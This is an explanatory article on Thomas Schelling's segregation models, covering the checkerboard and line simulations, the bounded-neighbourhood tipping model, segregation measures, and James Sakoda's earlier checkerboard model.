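# Schelling's segregation models: how individual choices produce separation that nobody chose

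## The question Schelling asked and the game theory it needs

Schelling's segregation models show how people from two groups can come to live apart. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) published them between 1969 and 1978. He wanted to know whether a city can separate by group when none of its residents wants separation, and he found that it can. People who want only about half of their neighbours to be from their own group, and who would be content in a mixed street, can still end up, by moving, in areas where nearly everyone is from the same group. Sociologists, physicists and computer scientists have rebuilt the models many times since. One of them, which can be played with coins on a checkerboard, is now a standard first example in courses on simulating societies.

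Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, observed that in almost any American metropolitan area it was easy to find districts that were nearly all white or nearly all black. Districts in which neither group made up more than about three-quarters of the population were rare, and they seldom stayed that way long enough for a resident to pay off a house. A family's move to a nearly all-white or all-black district therefore tells us little about whether it would have liked a mixed one, because there were few to choose from.

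A map of a divided city is poor evidence of what its residents want if mild and strong preferences can both produce the same division. Schelling pointed out that economists already know of many large outcomes that match nobody's wishes. Decisions to save, for example, can bring on a depression even though people don't generally want lower incomes.

### Organised action, income and individual choice

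Schelling distinguished three main sources of segregation. The first is organised action, legal or illegal, by which some people keep others out. The second is economic sorting. In the United States, colour is correlated with income, and income with where people live, so households would not be distributed at random even if they ignored colour. The third is individual choice, where households independently act on who lives where.

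Schelling's example of a church shows how the sources of segregation overlap. If whites bar blacks from their church, the segregation is organised. If members of each group simply feel more comfortable among their own, the congregations separate without any rule. If people then advertise rooms for rent on the church bulletin board, blacks will rent from blacks and whites from whites, though nobody designed the board for that purpose. Schelling counted separate channels of communication, above all separate languages, as a further mechanism. Money and discrimination also overlap, since people who pick a district with good schools also pick neighbours who care about schools. Income differences might even produce some initial separation and make people conscious of colour, after which individual avoidance could complete the separation. Removing the income differences at that point might not undo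 it.

Schelling built his models to isolate individual choice, though he did not think it the most important of the three causes of segregation. Organised exclusion raises questions of civil rights and economic sorting raises questions of fairness, so he allowed that individual choice might rank third. But he thought even the third most important cause of something as grave as American racial segregation deserved attention. His results therefore concern what individual choice could do if it acted alone. Finding out how much it has done in actual cities takes census data and historical research.

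### Agents, payoffs and equilibrium

The models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which what is good for one person depends on what others do. An *agent* is a person or household that can choose where to live. Each agent has a fixed *type*, the group it belongs to. Schelling required only that there be two recognisable groups and that everyone belong to one of them, so the groups could be boys and girls or officers and enlisted men as well as blacks and whites. An agent's *neighbourhood* is the set of places whose occupants matter to it. Its *payoff* is a number assigned to each possible arrangement, higher for arrangements the agent prefers.

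Two students, Ruth and Karl, come to lunch in an empty canteen with one table by the window and one by the wall. Each table counts as a neighbourhood. Both students want company, and both prefer the window. In the payoff matrix below, Ruth's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Karl by the window | Karl by the wall |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth by the window** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ruth by the wall** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

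A *best response* is the choice that gives an agent the highest payoff if everyone else's choices stay the same. If Karl sits by the wall, Ruth's best response is the wall, where she gets 1 instead of 0. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is an arrangement in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria, one with both by the window and one with both by the wall. At the wall, Ruth and Karl would each rather be at the window together, but either of them would get 0 by moving there alone.

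An equilibrium is thus not necessarily good. Schelling (1978), in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, illustrated this with a seating arrangement of his own, which may be an equilibrium although nobody likes it, and with the body of a hanged man, which is in equilibrium once it stops swinging. A wholly divided city can resemble the wall table. If members of each type will accept being a minority, but not a tiny one, nobody will move alone into an area occupied entirely by the other type. A group moving together could reach an acceptable share, but without some agreement, "somebody has to move first, and nobody will," as Schelling (1969) put it in *Models of Segregation*.

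In a variant of the canteen game, Karl is a teacher who likes to eat in peace and gets 3 whenever he sits alone, while Ruth's payoffs stay the same. If both are at the window, Karl's best response is to move to the wall, which raises his payoff by 1 and lowers Ruth's by 2. Ruth's loss is an *externality*, an effect of one agent's move on others that the mover does not take into account. Ruth then follows him to the wall, since 1 is better than 0. Karl returns to the window and Ruth follows again, so there is no Nash equilibrium as long as each must settle on one table. Games about where to live can also have several equilibria, some better than others, or none.

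Choosing a home is a game, like choosing a table, because how good an address is for someone depends on who lives around it, and those people are choosing too. Each move also changes two neighbourhoods. The mover's old neighbours of the same type lose one of their own, and residents of the other type at the new address gain a neighbour unlike themselves. Some of these people were content before but become dissatisfied and move as well, and their moves unsettle others. This can happen even if everyone is only looking for a tolerable street.

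Arithmetic limits which mixtures can satisfy both groups, however people move. Two groups cannot both be the majority in the same area, so if each insists on a majority, only complete separation satisfies them. If whites want to be at least three-quarters of an area and blacks at least one-third, no mixture satisfies both, because the two minimums add up to more than 100 percent. If whites want at least two-thirds and blacks at least one-fifth, a mixture satisfies both only when whites make up between two-thirds and four-fifths of the area.

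The limits are looser when each agent's neighbourhood is centred on itself. Schelling illustrated this with men and women seated alternately around a dinner table. If each person counts only themselves and the person on either side, everyone is outnumbered two to one by the opposite sex. If they count one seat further each way, everyone belongs to a majority of three in five. Schelling therefore made two kinds of model. In the *spatial proximity model*, also called the checkerboard model, each agent's neighbourhood is the set of places around its own. In the *bounded-neighbourhood model*, there is one area with fixed borders, and everyone inside cares about the mixture of the whole area.

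### Movers who do not look ahead

Unlike the players of textbook game theory, who choose by working out what the others will do, Schelling's movers respond only to current conditions. Each has a *threshold*, the smallest share of like neighbours it will accept without wanting to move. When its turn comes, a mover whose neighbourhood falls short goes to the nearest place that meets the threshold at that moment, without considering whether the next person's move will change that. Game theorists call such behaviour myopic. In the 1969 article, Schelling noted that the bounded-neighbourhood model left out expectations, speculation, concerted action and any limit on the other places where people could go.

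These movers also take the nearest acceptable place and do not search for the best one. The philosopher Rainer Hegselmann showed in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* (2017), a long history of the model, that this behaviour fits two accounts. If agents have a *flat utility*, a payoff that is equally high for every neighbourhood meeting the threshold and zero for the rest, then all acceptable places are equally good, and an agent who takes the nearest one is getting the most it can. If the payoff instead keeps rising with every additional like neighbour, an agent who stops at the threshold is settling for "good enough" and passing up something better.

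Whether a finished board is a Nash equilibrium can depend on which of the two accounts we use. Under flat utility it is one, because contented agents have nothing to gain by moving and any discontented agents have no acceptable vacancy to move to. Under a rising payoff it may not be, because a contented agent with half its neighbours like itself could still do better in a vacant place where four-fifths are. In a teaching essay of 1972, Schelling himself suggested dropping the notion of being satisfied and letting everyone compare all the vacant places and take the best.

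The economist Rajiv Sethi saw this looseness as a strength. In *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* (2017), he argued that Schelling was free to invent new methods because he was unconcerned with the professional norms of his day, and he gave the checkerboard model as an example. The looseness also left later theorists much to settle, starting with what exactly the agents want.

### How to measure separation

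Schelling's main measure was the average share of like neighbours, meaning the share of each agent's neighbours that are of its own type, averaged over all agents. The baseline for two types of equal size is about one half, and a random scatter on Schelling's board gave 53 per cent for one type and 46 for the other. He also counted clusters, the unbroken groups of one type, and the share of agents with no neighbour of the opposite type, which was about 10 per cent in the random scatter. No single number is enough, because different patterns can produce the same value. A regular pattern of alternating two-by-two blocks has the same average as a random scatter, since everybody has as many like neighbours as unlike. Sociologists who work with census data usually rely on the *dissimilarity index*, which needs a city already divided into areas. Each area has some share of the city's type-A residents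 and some share of its type-B residents. The index is half the sum, over all areas, of the differences between these two shares, regardless of sign. If one of two districts holds 80 of a city's 100 As and 20 of its 100 Bs, and the other district holds the rest, the index is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6, and 60 of the As would have to change districts before both had the city's mixture. The index runs from 0, where every area has that mixture, to 1, where no area contains both types. It depends heavily on where the borders lie. A city of alternating all-A and all-B blocks scores 1 if the areas are single blocks and 0 if each area is a pair of adjacent blocks.

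### Schelling, Sakoda and the name of the model

Schelling was already well known for his work on bargaining and nuclear strategy when he turned to segregation. He first set out the models at length in a May 1969 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. The historians of economics Chassonnery-Zaïgouche and Larrouy (2014), in *Reshaping Standard Microeconomics for Political Action*, treat the project as an example of tools from the theory of war games being applied to domestic policy. A short article of 1969, which shared the memorandum's title, *Models of Segregation*, presented the model on a line and the bounded-neighbourhood model. The full set, including the checkerboard, appeared in a journal in 1971, and Schelling's 1978 book brought a shortened version to a much wider public.

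By Schelling's own account, which Hegselmann retells, the idea began on an aeroplane, where he had nothing to read and passed the time moving symbols along a line on paper. At home he tried it in two dimensions with coins from his son's collection, but could not work out how to fit a coin in among the others. The economist Herbert Scarf suggested a checkerboard with some squares left empty. Schelling then sat at the coffee table with his twelve-year-old and moved the coins representing discontented people by hand.

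James Sakoda devised a similar model in the spring of 1948, by Hegselmann's dating, some twenty years before Schelling. He was a Californian social psychologist of Japanese descent whom the US government interned during the Second World War, along with the rest of the Japanese American population of the West Coast. He studied the social life of the camps from the inside, and his 1949 Berkeley dissertation dealt with one of them, Minidoka in Idaho. A five-page appendix described a game with red and black checkers on a six-by-six board. The pieces approached others of their own colour in one round and withdrew from the other colour in the next. They ended in separate clusters with a gap between them, and Sakoda compared the result to the formation of factions and ghettos.

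In 1971 Sakoda published a computerised version. Each piece now had one attitude towards its own group and another towards the other group, typically +1, 0 or −1. It moved to the best square within reach, based on its attitudes to every other piece on the board, with distant pieces counting less. In one run relevant to Schelling's puzzle, pieces with a negative attitude towards the other group and a neutral one towards their own separated about as completely as pieces with a negative attitude towards the other group and a positive one towards their own. Sakoda's article appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* and Schelling's in the second.

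Hegselmann argues that in a certain sense Schelling's model is an instance of Sakoda's. If a piece values each like neighbour at +1 and each unlike neighbour at −1, counts only the eight surrounding squares, and accepts any place where the total is at least zero, it will stay exactly where it has at least as many like neighbours as unlike ones. This is Schelling's rule for people who do not want to be in the minority. Hegselmann acknowledges that the translation drops Sakoda's weighing of the whole board and his rule of always taking the best square, and readers who think those essential will say that there are two models. In either case, Sakoda's checkerboard came first. Schelling contributed the finding that made the model famous, that a modest threshold is enough to divide a board, as well as the bounded-neighbourhood model. Neither man borrowed from the other. Sakoda's appendix lay unpublished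 in a university library, and Schelling's memorandum hardly circulated outside RAND.

Schelling's model became much better known than Sakoda's. Hegselmann counted 3,440 citations of Schelling's 1971 article on Google Scholar by 2016, and 198 of Sakoda's. This is partly because Schelling's model was easier to run. Anyone could do it in minutes with a handful of coins and watch the clusters form, while a single run of Sakoda's 1971 model would have taken hours by hand, and his computer had no screen. Schelling also wrote explicitly about racial segregation when it was among the most heated issues in American politics, whereas Sakoda offered a general scheme for social interaction. Hegselmann also points to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of eminent scientists to receive more than their share of credit.

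That last cause is the hardest to establish. Among the few social scientists who used computers in the 1960s and 1970s, Sakoda was well known and Schelling was not. Schelling's eminence also did not keep his name attached to his model of neighbourhood tipping, in which a change in the mixture causes further change. That model is now better known as the threshold model of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who had acknowledged his debt to Schelling. Hegselmann admits that he cannot explain why. He thinks Sakoda could have kept his claim by publishing a guide to programming the model when personal computers arrived in the 1980s, but Sakoda did not write one. Sakoda died in 2005, the year Schelling won the Nobel Prize. The only obituary Hegselmann could find was from the British Origami Society, whose members knew Sakoda for his paper folding.

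## Schelling's experiments with counters on a line and a board

The spatial proximity model has two versions, one on a line and one on a board. The line version is easier to start with because a reader can follow every move by eye.

### Seventy agents in a row

Schelling went down a column of random digits and wrote one symbol for each odd digit and another for each even one. Seventy digits happened to give him 35 of each type. They form one continuous row, broken here into tens so that the places are easy to count:

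```
places  1-10    0+000++0+0
places 11-20    0++00+++0+
places 21-30    +0++00++00
places 31-40    ++00++0+0+
places 41-50    00+++0++00
places 51-60    000+++000+
places 61-70    00++0+0++0
```

Each symbol is an agent. Its neighbourhood is the four agents on each side, and it wants at least four of these eight to be of its own type. Counting itself, it wants a bare majority of five in nine. Agents near the ends of the row have fewer neighbours and want at least half of them to be of their own type. By this rule, 12 pluses and 14 zeros start out discontented.

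The discontented agents take turns from left to right. Each moves to the nearest point, measured by the number of agents it passes, where at least half its neighbours will be like itself when it arrives. It squeezes in between two others, and the row closes the gap it left. An agent that has become content before its turn stays where it is. One that becomes discontented in the meantime waits until the original 26 have had their turns.

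The plus in second place moves first, since only one of its five neighbours is a plus. It passes six agents and stops between the zero in eighth place and the plus in ninth, where it has two pluses on either side. The pluses that started in sixth and seventh place go next, and both settle beside it. The left end of the row changes like this:

```
start           0+000++0+00++00+
after 1 move    0000++0++00++00+
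after 2 moves   0000+0+++00++00+
after 3 moves   00000++++00++00+
```

Three moves have produced a block of five zeros and a block of four pluses, although no mover asked for more than half.

The moves also affect agents that have not moved. The plus in twelfth place starts out discontented, with three like neighbours. The first mover lands four places to its left and pushes a zero out of its range, which gives it a fourth like neighbour, so it stays put when its turn comes. The zero in eleventh place starts out content, with exactly four like neighbours. When the second mover squeezes in on its left, the zero that was its fourth neighbour on that side becomes the fifth and no longer counts. The zero in eleventh place now has three like neighbours and is discontented. Then the zero next to it leaves for the left end, and it has two. (Schelling had that neighbour pass four pluses, though it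 would have been content after three.)

By the end of the first round, eight agents are newly discontented:

```
00000000++++0+++++++++0000++000+0+0+++0+++++++++0000000000000000++++++
```

The zero from eleventh place is now thirteenth, stranded between four pluses and nine. After a second round nobody is discontented:

```
00000000+++++++++++++++0000000000+++++++++++++++0000000000000000++++++
```

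The final row has six clusters, of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 agents. Schelling seems to have made a copying error, because the row has 36 pluses and 34 zeros. The isolated zero should have moved left past four pluses, making the first cluster nine agents long.

The error doesn't affect the main result, which depends only on the number of borders between clusters. The 70 agents have 540 neighbours in all, eight each minus those missing at the ends. Unlike neighbours occur only around the five borders, 20 at each, which leaves 440 like neighbours out of 540, or 81.5 per cent, though the agents required only 50. Thirty of the 70 agents have no neighbour of the other type.

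The agents would have been satisfied with much less separation. If pluses and zeros alternated, everyone except a few agents near the ends would have four like neighbours out of eight. Alternating pairs or clusters of five would also satisfy them. The moves produced clusters of about twelve because each arrival makes neighbours of the same type more likely to stay and neighbours of the other type more likely to leave. Nothing breaks the clusters up, since agents in the middle have no reason to leave. Schelling also considered people who refuse to be outnumbered but want two or three neighbours of the other type. They would keep moving towards the edge of their own cluster without crossing it, and the clusters would stay as they were.

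Schelling also tried a row of 72 agents, 30 of them discontented, which settled into six clusters after one round. Results for other random rows ranged from five clusters averaging 14 agents to seven or eight clusters averaging nine or ten. The order of moves made little difference. When he shortened the neighbourhood to three agents on either side, clusters averaged seven or eight agents, still about twice the minimum of four needed to satisfy everyone.

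### Why a smaller minority forms larger clusters

Schelling next made the types unequal by rolling a die for each zero in the first row and removing 17 of the 35. All 18 remaining zeros were now discontented, but only three of the pluses were. In one round the zeros gathered into a single block, with 15 pluses on one side of it and 20 on the other.

The minority's clusters grow in absolute size as the minority shrinks. A minority agent can settle only where at least four of the eight nearest agents belong to the minority. In a long random row, the chance that a given spot meets this condition is 64 per cent if the minority is half the population, about 6 per cent if it is a fifth, and half of one per cent if it is a tenth. A fivefold drop in the minority's share thus makes acceptable spots more than a hundred times rarer, and all the discontented members of the minority move to the few that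 remain, which Schelling called growth nodes. He estimated that with a minority of one-tenth the average cluster would have upwards of 100 members, provided the row was long enough to contain a growth node.

Limiting how far people can travel can give them the neighbours they want after a shorter journey than if all had been free to go anywhere. Suppose a member of a small minority cannot reach any place where half its neighbours would be its own type, and so settles for the nearest place with three out of eight. Groups of three are much more common than groups of four, so the movers stop at many small nodes close by. Those nodes grow as others arrive, until everyone has at least half like neighbours. In Schelling's account the travel limit can stand in for an agreement to move together. It can also stand in for foresight, since a mover who could look ahead would stop beside three of its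 own kind, knowing that a fifth would join them.

### The checkerboard

Schelling's board had 208 squares in 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 counters of two types scattered at random. He advised leaving 25 to 30 per cent of the squares vacant, to give movers a real choice without making the board too empty, but about a third of this board was vacant.

A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it, or on five squares at an edge and three in a corner. A counter is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own type. Otherwise it moves to the nearest vacant square where it would be content, counting steps horizontally and vertically. Hegselmann noticed that Schelling did not say what happens when two such squares are equally near or when there are none. He suggests choosing at random in the first case and staying put in the second. Schelling estimated that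 a reader with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper could finish a run in about ten minutes.

On the starting board, 25 counters of one type and 18 of the other are discontented. As on the line, each move can make other counters discontented. Suppose a zero has two zeros and two pluses as neighbours, which is just enough zeros to keep it content. If one of those zeros leaves, only one in three of its neighbours is a zero. If a plus instead arrives on a vacant square beside it, only two in five are zeros. Either change makes it discontented, although its preference is the same as before.

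Such a chain reaction always stops, because every move raises the number of neighbouring pairs of like counters on the board minus the number of unlike pairs. A discontented counter has more unlike neighbours than like ones, so removing it raises this difference by at least one. On its new square it has at least as many like neighbours as unlike, so placing it there cannot lower the difference. The difference can never exceed the number of neighbouring pairs that fit on the board, so the moves eventually run out. By then, either every counter is content or the discontented ones have no acceptable square to move to.

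A high difference also means a separated board, so each move shifts the board towards separation, even when it leaves some individuals worse off. This argument does not apply to the line, where a newcomer pushes its new neighbours apart and so changes who neighbours whom. For the line, Schelling relied on trials, and he warned that some rows might need more than two rounds.

He moved the counters in two different orders from the same starting board. In one run he worked outwards from the centre. On average, five-sixths of a zero's neighbours ended up being zeros and four-fifths of a plus's neighbours were pluses, compared with about half for both at the start. A board tiled with solid seven-by-seven blocks would have the same mix of neighbours. The number of counters with no unlike neighbour rose from 13 to 54 of the 138. In the other run he worked downwards from the upper left corner, and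 separation went further. The average neighbourhood, including the counter at its centre, was 90 per cent one type, and two-thirds of the counters had no unlike neighbour.

Schelling concluded that the order of moves matters a great deal for the particular pattern but not very much for its general character. However, he compared only two runs, and the share of counters with no unlike neighbours differed widely between them, at 39 per cent and two-thirds. Both orders still led to patterns far from the random scatter.

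### How much the agents demand

When both types wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, the separation was slight, with fewer than three like neighbours for every two unlike ones on the finished board. Schelling could only approximate the fraction because a counter has at most eight neighbours. He asked for one like neighbour out of four or fewer and two out of five or more. When both types wanted at least half, there were more than four like neighbours for each unlike one, and the clusters were obvious.

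The effect rises steeply between about 35 and 50 per cent because a higher demand makes more agents discontented at the start, and each move then leads more of the agents who were content to move too. Each mover also goes to a place with more of its own type, and so becomes a like neighbour to more agents. When both types demand more than half, arithmetic also limits how mixed neighbourhoods can be, and these limits are only a little looser on the board than in an area with fixed borders.

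Schelling also made one type more demanding than the other. On this board 77 zeros wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, while 72 pluses wanted about half. The pluses ended up only somewhat more separated, with 2.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, compared with 2 for the zeros. Whenever a plus has a zero next to it, that zero has a plus next to it, so the two types have the same total number of unlike neighbours. If they are about equally numerous, one can be more separated than the other only by packing more closely together and so having more neighbours of its own type.

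The pluses, the more demanding type, ended up more crowded, averaging 5.35 neighbours to the zeros' 4.55. When Schelling drew a line between the two territories and divided up the vacant squares, 17 per cent of the pluses' territory was empty and 37 per cent of the zeros'. He imagined a beach where surfers like to keep to themselves and swimmers are even keener to avoid surfboards. The model suggests that the two groups would separate and that the surfers would have more room per head. He did not think this translated easily into housing, where incomes, family sizes and the price of land strongly influence density.

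### Unequal numbers on the board

Schelling then had both types demand at least two like neighbours, with about twice as many pluses as zeros. In a random scatter, a zero has one like neighbour for every two unlike ones. After the moves, it had two like neighbours for every unlike one, so the ratio rose fourfold. For the pluses the ratio doubled, from two to one to four to one. The zeros were also more crowded, with about 17 per cent of their territory vacant, compared with 36 per cent of the pluses' territory. In another run, the pluses outnumbered the zeros by almost four to one and the zeros were more demanding. The zeros averaged 6.8 neighbours, on squares that allowed at most 7.

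For a more extreme case, he set 15 zeros among about five times as many pluses and extended the neighbourhood to the 24 squares around each counter. A zero was content with just two other zeros in those squares, and a plus was discontented only if zeros made up more than a third of the counters around it. Eleven zeros and one plus were discontented at the start. The zeros moved into a few clumps, and in the end almost three-quarters of a zero's immediate neighbours were zeros.

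The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose newcomers arrive one at a time in an area occupied entirely by the other type. The first has nobody to join. The second, if it wants any company of its own type, can only join the first, and the third can only join those two. All the newcomers end up in one cluster, even if they want only a little company. If the cluster grows dense enough, even tolerant residents nearby begin to leave, until only newcomers remain there. Someone who saw the area later might suppose that the newcomers had insisted on keeping to themselves, or that the residents had refused to have them nearby.

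Schelling also noted that larger neighbourhoods seemed to weaken separation when demands were moderate and the types were about equal in number. He doubted this would hold for stronger demands or more unequal numbers.

### Agents who are indifferent to the other type, and agents who want a mixture

In the runs so far, an unlike neighbour counts against a place because it lowers the share of like ones. Schelling also tried agents who didn't care about the other type. Each wanted three like neighbours on the eight squares around it, or two out of five along an edge, and treated an unlike neighbour exactly like a vacant square. Such an agent would be satisfied with three like neighbours and five unlike ones. Yet just over 75 per cent of neighbours on the finished board were alike, and 38 per cent of counters had no unlike neighbour. That is almost the same as on the board worked from the centre,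 where everyone refused to be outnumbered. In Schelling's terms the agents congregate, and this separates the types as a by-product, because agents who gather with their own type leave mixed areas and take up squares that the other type might have used.

He then tried agents who wanted a mixture, on boards where one type was just over half as numerous as the other. In one version, an agent with eight neighbours wanted between three and six of them to be like itself, with similar limits for agents with fewer neighbours. In the other version, agents had no limits but preferred five like neighbours out of eight, then four or six, then three or seven, and so on down to none.

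These boards took far more moves to settle, and more agents might never find a satisfactory place. There were too few members of the minority for everyone who wanted one nearby, so they had to be shared out, and Schelling described them as "rationed". On the finished boards they tended to lie in long thin lines instead of compact clusters, which let many members of the majority be next to one. Mixture therefore produced patterns as far from random as the separated ones. Schelling remarked that such order is to be expected whenever mixture comes from choice and not from chance.

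The boards also developed empty zones. When one type fills an area densely, the agents in the middle have no unlike neighbours and leave. Nobody of either type then wants the vacated squares. The agents along the edge stay because they are in contact with the other type, so the edge of the empty zone is stable. These runs were tentative and leave open what happens in general when everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood, which game theorists later analysed formally.

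These results are much less well known than the rest. Schelling complained in 2006, in a passage that Hegselmann quotes, that people usually cited the shorter version of the model in his 1978 book. He had seen no reference to his results for agents who strongly prefer neighbours of the opposite type. He thought such preferences very plausible where the groups differ in something other than colour, especially when one type is scarce.

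### Experiments done by hand

Schelling called his results crude and abstract. He said that his samples were too small for serious generalisation and offered his findings as hypotheses. The percentages described an artificial checkerboard, and he thought they were unlikely to match any quantity in the living world. He thought comparisons between runs, such as the effect of making a minority smaller, were more likely to carry over.

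Schelling moved the counters by hand and eye, and on the board he did not strictly follow any order. Signs of this on the line are a miscopied counter in the final row and a different count of discontented agents in the starting row. His 1969 article reports 24, but applying the rule strictly gives 26, the number in his 1971 paper. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect his conclusions.

Schelling had his own computer program by 1972, but for years he urged readers to use coins because the computers he had access to could print only the final board, not the moves that led to it. Later programs could show both, and on a larger scale. The science writer Brian Hayes (2013) first came across the model in a demonstration program with a few thousand squares.

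### Why the patterns do not reveal the motives

One aim of Schelling's 1969 RAND memorandum was to find out how far an observer could infer people's preferences from the fact that they live apart. In his 1971 paper he concluded that this is usually impossible. The clearest evidence is a pair of boards with nearly the same neighbour counts. On the first, everyone refused to be outnumbered, while on the second, everyone wanted three neighbours of their own type and ignored the other type. Schelling invited readers to guess which demands had produced the second board, and warned that they might suppose people had wanted a slightly lower share of like neighbours than on the first, when in fact they had demanded no share at all. A few individuals on the second board have more unlike neighbours than anyone on the first, but that is weak evidence that one population disliked being outnumbered and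 the other did not.

A mixed pattern can be just as uninformative about people's preferences. On the line, alternating pluses and zeros would satisfy people who never notice type and, except near the ends, people who refuse to be outnumbered. From the row alone, an observer could not tell whether one move could set off a chain of others.

The patterns still carry some information. Boards made with a demand of one-third look different from those made with a demand of one-half, and someone who already knew the rule of movement, the size of a neighbourhood and the starting positions could tell them apart. An observer of an actual city knows none of these things in advance. The mathematician Richard Elwes singles out a passage of *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* in which Schelling warned that predicting a crowd's behaviour from what one knows of its members' intentions is as risky as inferring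 their intentions from the crowd's behaviour.

The differences in density are a good example. On Schelling's boards the minority ended up more crowded than the majority, although nobody was poor and nobody cared how many neighbours they had, only how many, or what share, were like themselves. An observer who found the same pattern in a city might put it down to poverty or a liking for company.

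## One neighbourhood with fixed borders, and how it tips

In Schelling's bounded-neighbourhood model, people care about the mix of the whole area rather than who lives next door. Schelling thought the model might suit a club, a university or a workplace even better than housing.

Everyone prefers this area to the alternatives and will live there unless there are too many of the other type. Schelling called each person's limit their tolerance, and it varies from person to person. He meant it as a comparative measure, because a white resident who leaves early may dislike black neighbours more than others do or may just have a more attractive place to go. Outsiders move in if the current ratio is within their limit, and residents leave if it exceeds theirs. They know the ratio exactly but, as in the board model, do not look ahead. People enter in order of tolerance, starting with the most tolerant,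 and leave in the reverse order.

### From tolerances to curves

Suppose that 100 whites and 100 blacks might live in the area. Line up the whites from the most to the least tolerant. The first in line accepts up to *r* blacks for every white, the last accepts none, and the limits in between fall in a straight line. This is the whites' *tolerance schedule*. If *W* whites live in the area, they are the first *W* in the line, and all of them are content as long as the last of them is. That person accepts *r*(1 − *W*/100) blacks per white, so the number of blacks that *W* whites will accept is

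*B* = *rW*(1 − *W*/100)

| Whites present | Blacks they accept if *r* = 2 | Blacks they accept if *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 45 |
| 20 | 32 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 125 |
| 80 | 32 | 80 |
| 90 | 18 | 45 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The curve is an arch. Ten whites accept few blacks because even very tolerant people have a limit and there are only ten of them, and ninety whites accept few because some of them have very low limits. If blacks have the same schedule, their curve is the same arch with the types exchanged, *W* = *rB*(1 − *B*/100).

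One chart can show both arches, with the number of whites along the bottom and the number of blacks up the side. The whites' arch stands on the bottom axis, and the blacks' arch lies on its side against the vertical axis. At any point under the whites' arch, all the whites present are content and more come in. Above it, some leave. Blacks come in to the left of their own arch and leave to the right of it. The area can settle only where the arches cross, or where one group has gone and all of the other has moved in.

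### Why some mixtures last and others do not

With *r* = 2 the arches cross at 50 whites and 50 blacks, and everyone there is content. But if one white moves away, up to 57 blacks would be content with the remaining 49 whites, so more blacks move in. The whites' arch never rises above 50, so no group of whites, however tolerant, will accept 51 blacks. Whites begin to leave, each departure worsens the ratio for those who remain, and eventually all the whites are gone. If a black resident had moved away first, the area would have become all white.

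With *r* = 5, the arches cross at 80 whites and 80 blacks. Suppose ten whites leave. Up to 83 blacks would accept living with the remaining 70 whites, so three more blacks enter. But up to 78 whites are content alongside 83 blacks, so eight whites come back. With 78 whites, only 80 blacks are content, so three blacks leave and the last two whites return.

These cases differ in how strongly each type reacts to the other. When the numbers are equal, the formula gives a crossing at 100(1 − 1/*r*) of each type. Near that point, if *r* is greater than 2, one extra black resident drives out 1/(*r* − 2) white residents. If *r* is 5, a third of a white resident leaves, which draws in a ninth of a black resident, and the disturbance dies away. If *r* is 2.5, two white residents leave, which draws in four more black residents, and the disturbance grows. The two reactions balance at *r* = 3. A stable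 mixture therefore needs, by Schelling's own figures, a most tolerant white resident who would accept being outnumbered by more than three to one and a median white resident who would accept more than 1.5 to one, with the same for black residents.

Even at *r* = 5, an area with 100 whites and no blacks is also in equilibrium, since a black household moving in alone would face a ratio of 100 to one, and none accepts more than five to one. The same is true of an area with 100 blacks and no whites. Both of these and the mixture of 80 and 80 are Nash equilibria, because no household gains by moving alone. The curves also cross at two points in between, which the teaching chapter *Residential Segregation* (2009) calculates at about 25 of one type and 95 of the other. These points are unstable, so if somewhat more than 25 blacks entered an all-white area together, the numbers would move on to 80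 and 80, and if fewer entered, they would leave again. Schelling found that the area also reaches 80 and 80 from any start with slightly over 40 of each.

### When one type is more numerous

Schelling's opening example had 100 whites and 50 blacks, with *r* = 2 for both. Twenty-five of each could live together contentedly. But up to 85 whites would be content next to 25 blacks, so more whites move in, and no group of blacks, of any size, accepts more than 25 whites. The blacks leave and the area becomes all white. The arches also cross at about 22 whites and 34 blacks, but that mixture is unstable, so small differences at the start decide the outcome. In *Residential Segregation*, an area that starts with 5 whites and 8 blacks ends up all black, but with 7 blacks it ends up all white.

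Raising *r* to 5, which gave a lasting mixture when the types were equal in number, is not enough here. With all 50 blacks present, up to 88 whites would be content to live there, but no number of blacks would accept more than 62 whites. *A dynamical systems model of unorganized segregation* (Haw and Hogan, 2017) gives the exact condition for a lasting mixture with straight-line schedules and any two group sizes. By this formula, if the whites' *r* is 5, the blacks' *r* must be above about 3.5 when the groups are equal in number and above about 7.6 when whites are twice as numerous. This agrees with Schelling's conclusion that a stable mixture generally needs a minority more tolerant than the majority.

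Schelling's remedy was to limit numbers. If only the 40 most tolerant whites may live in the area, 40 of the 50 blacks are content to join them, and the mixture is stable. The cap works because it stops whites from entering in numbers that would drive the blacks out. It makes no difference whether a rule keeps the other 60 whites out or they stay away because they cannot stand any black neighbours. More tolerance can therefore destroy a mixture. *Schelling Redux* (Dokumacı and Sandholm, 2007) gives an example with twice as many whites as blacks, in which no mixture lasted when every white accepted at least three blacks per white. Replacing a large part of these whites with people who accepted at most one black for every two whites made a mixture of about 40 and 40 stable.

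Capping only the total population is a less reliable way to keep the neighbourhood mixed. Schelling found that it lets the ratio drift as people come and go, until it passes one type's tolerance limit. Dokumacı and Sandholm found the same problem with taxes that rose as the area filled up. When both types paid the same tax, the population settled at about 76, nearly all white. When the tax on black residents began at a higher population than the tax on white residents, the population settled at about 40 of each.

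The shape of a tolerance schedule can matter more than its general level. Suppose each of 100 whites and 100 blacks accepts up to 1.1 of the other type for each of their own. All 200 can live together, and if nine whites leave, they will come back. If ten leave, the ratio passes 1.1 and the other 90 follow. Now suppose instead that the Nth most tolerant person of each type accepts a ratio of up to 90/N. The 81 most tolerant people of each type accept more than before, the median person accepts 1.8 instead of 1.1, and even the least tolerant accepts 0.9. Yet no mixture lasts, because even at 90 of each type, a small change sends the area towards being all white or all black.

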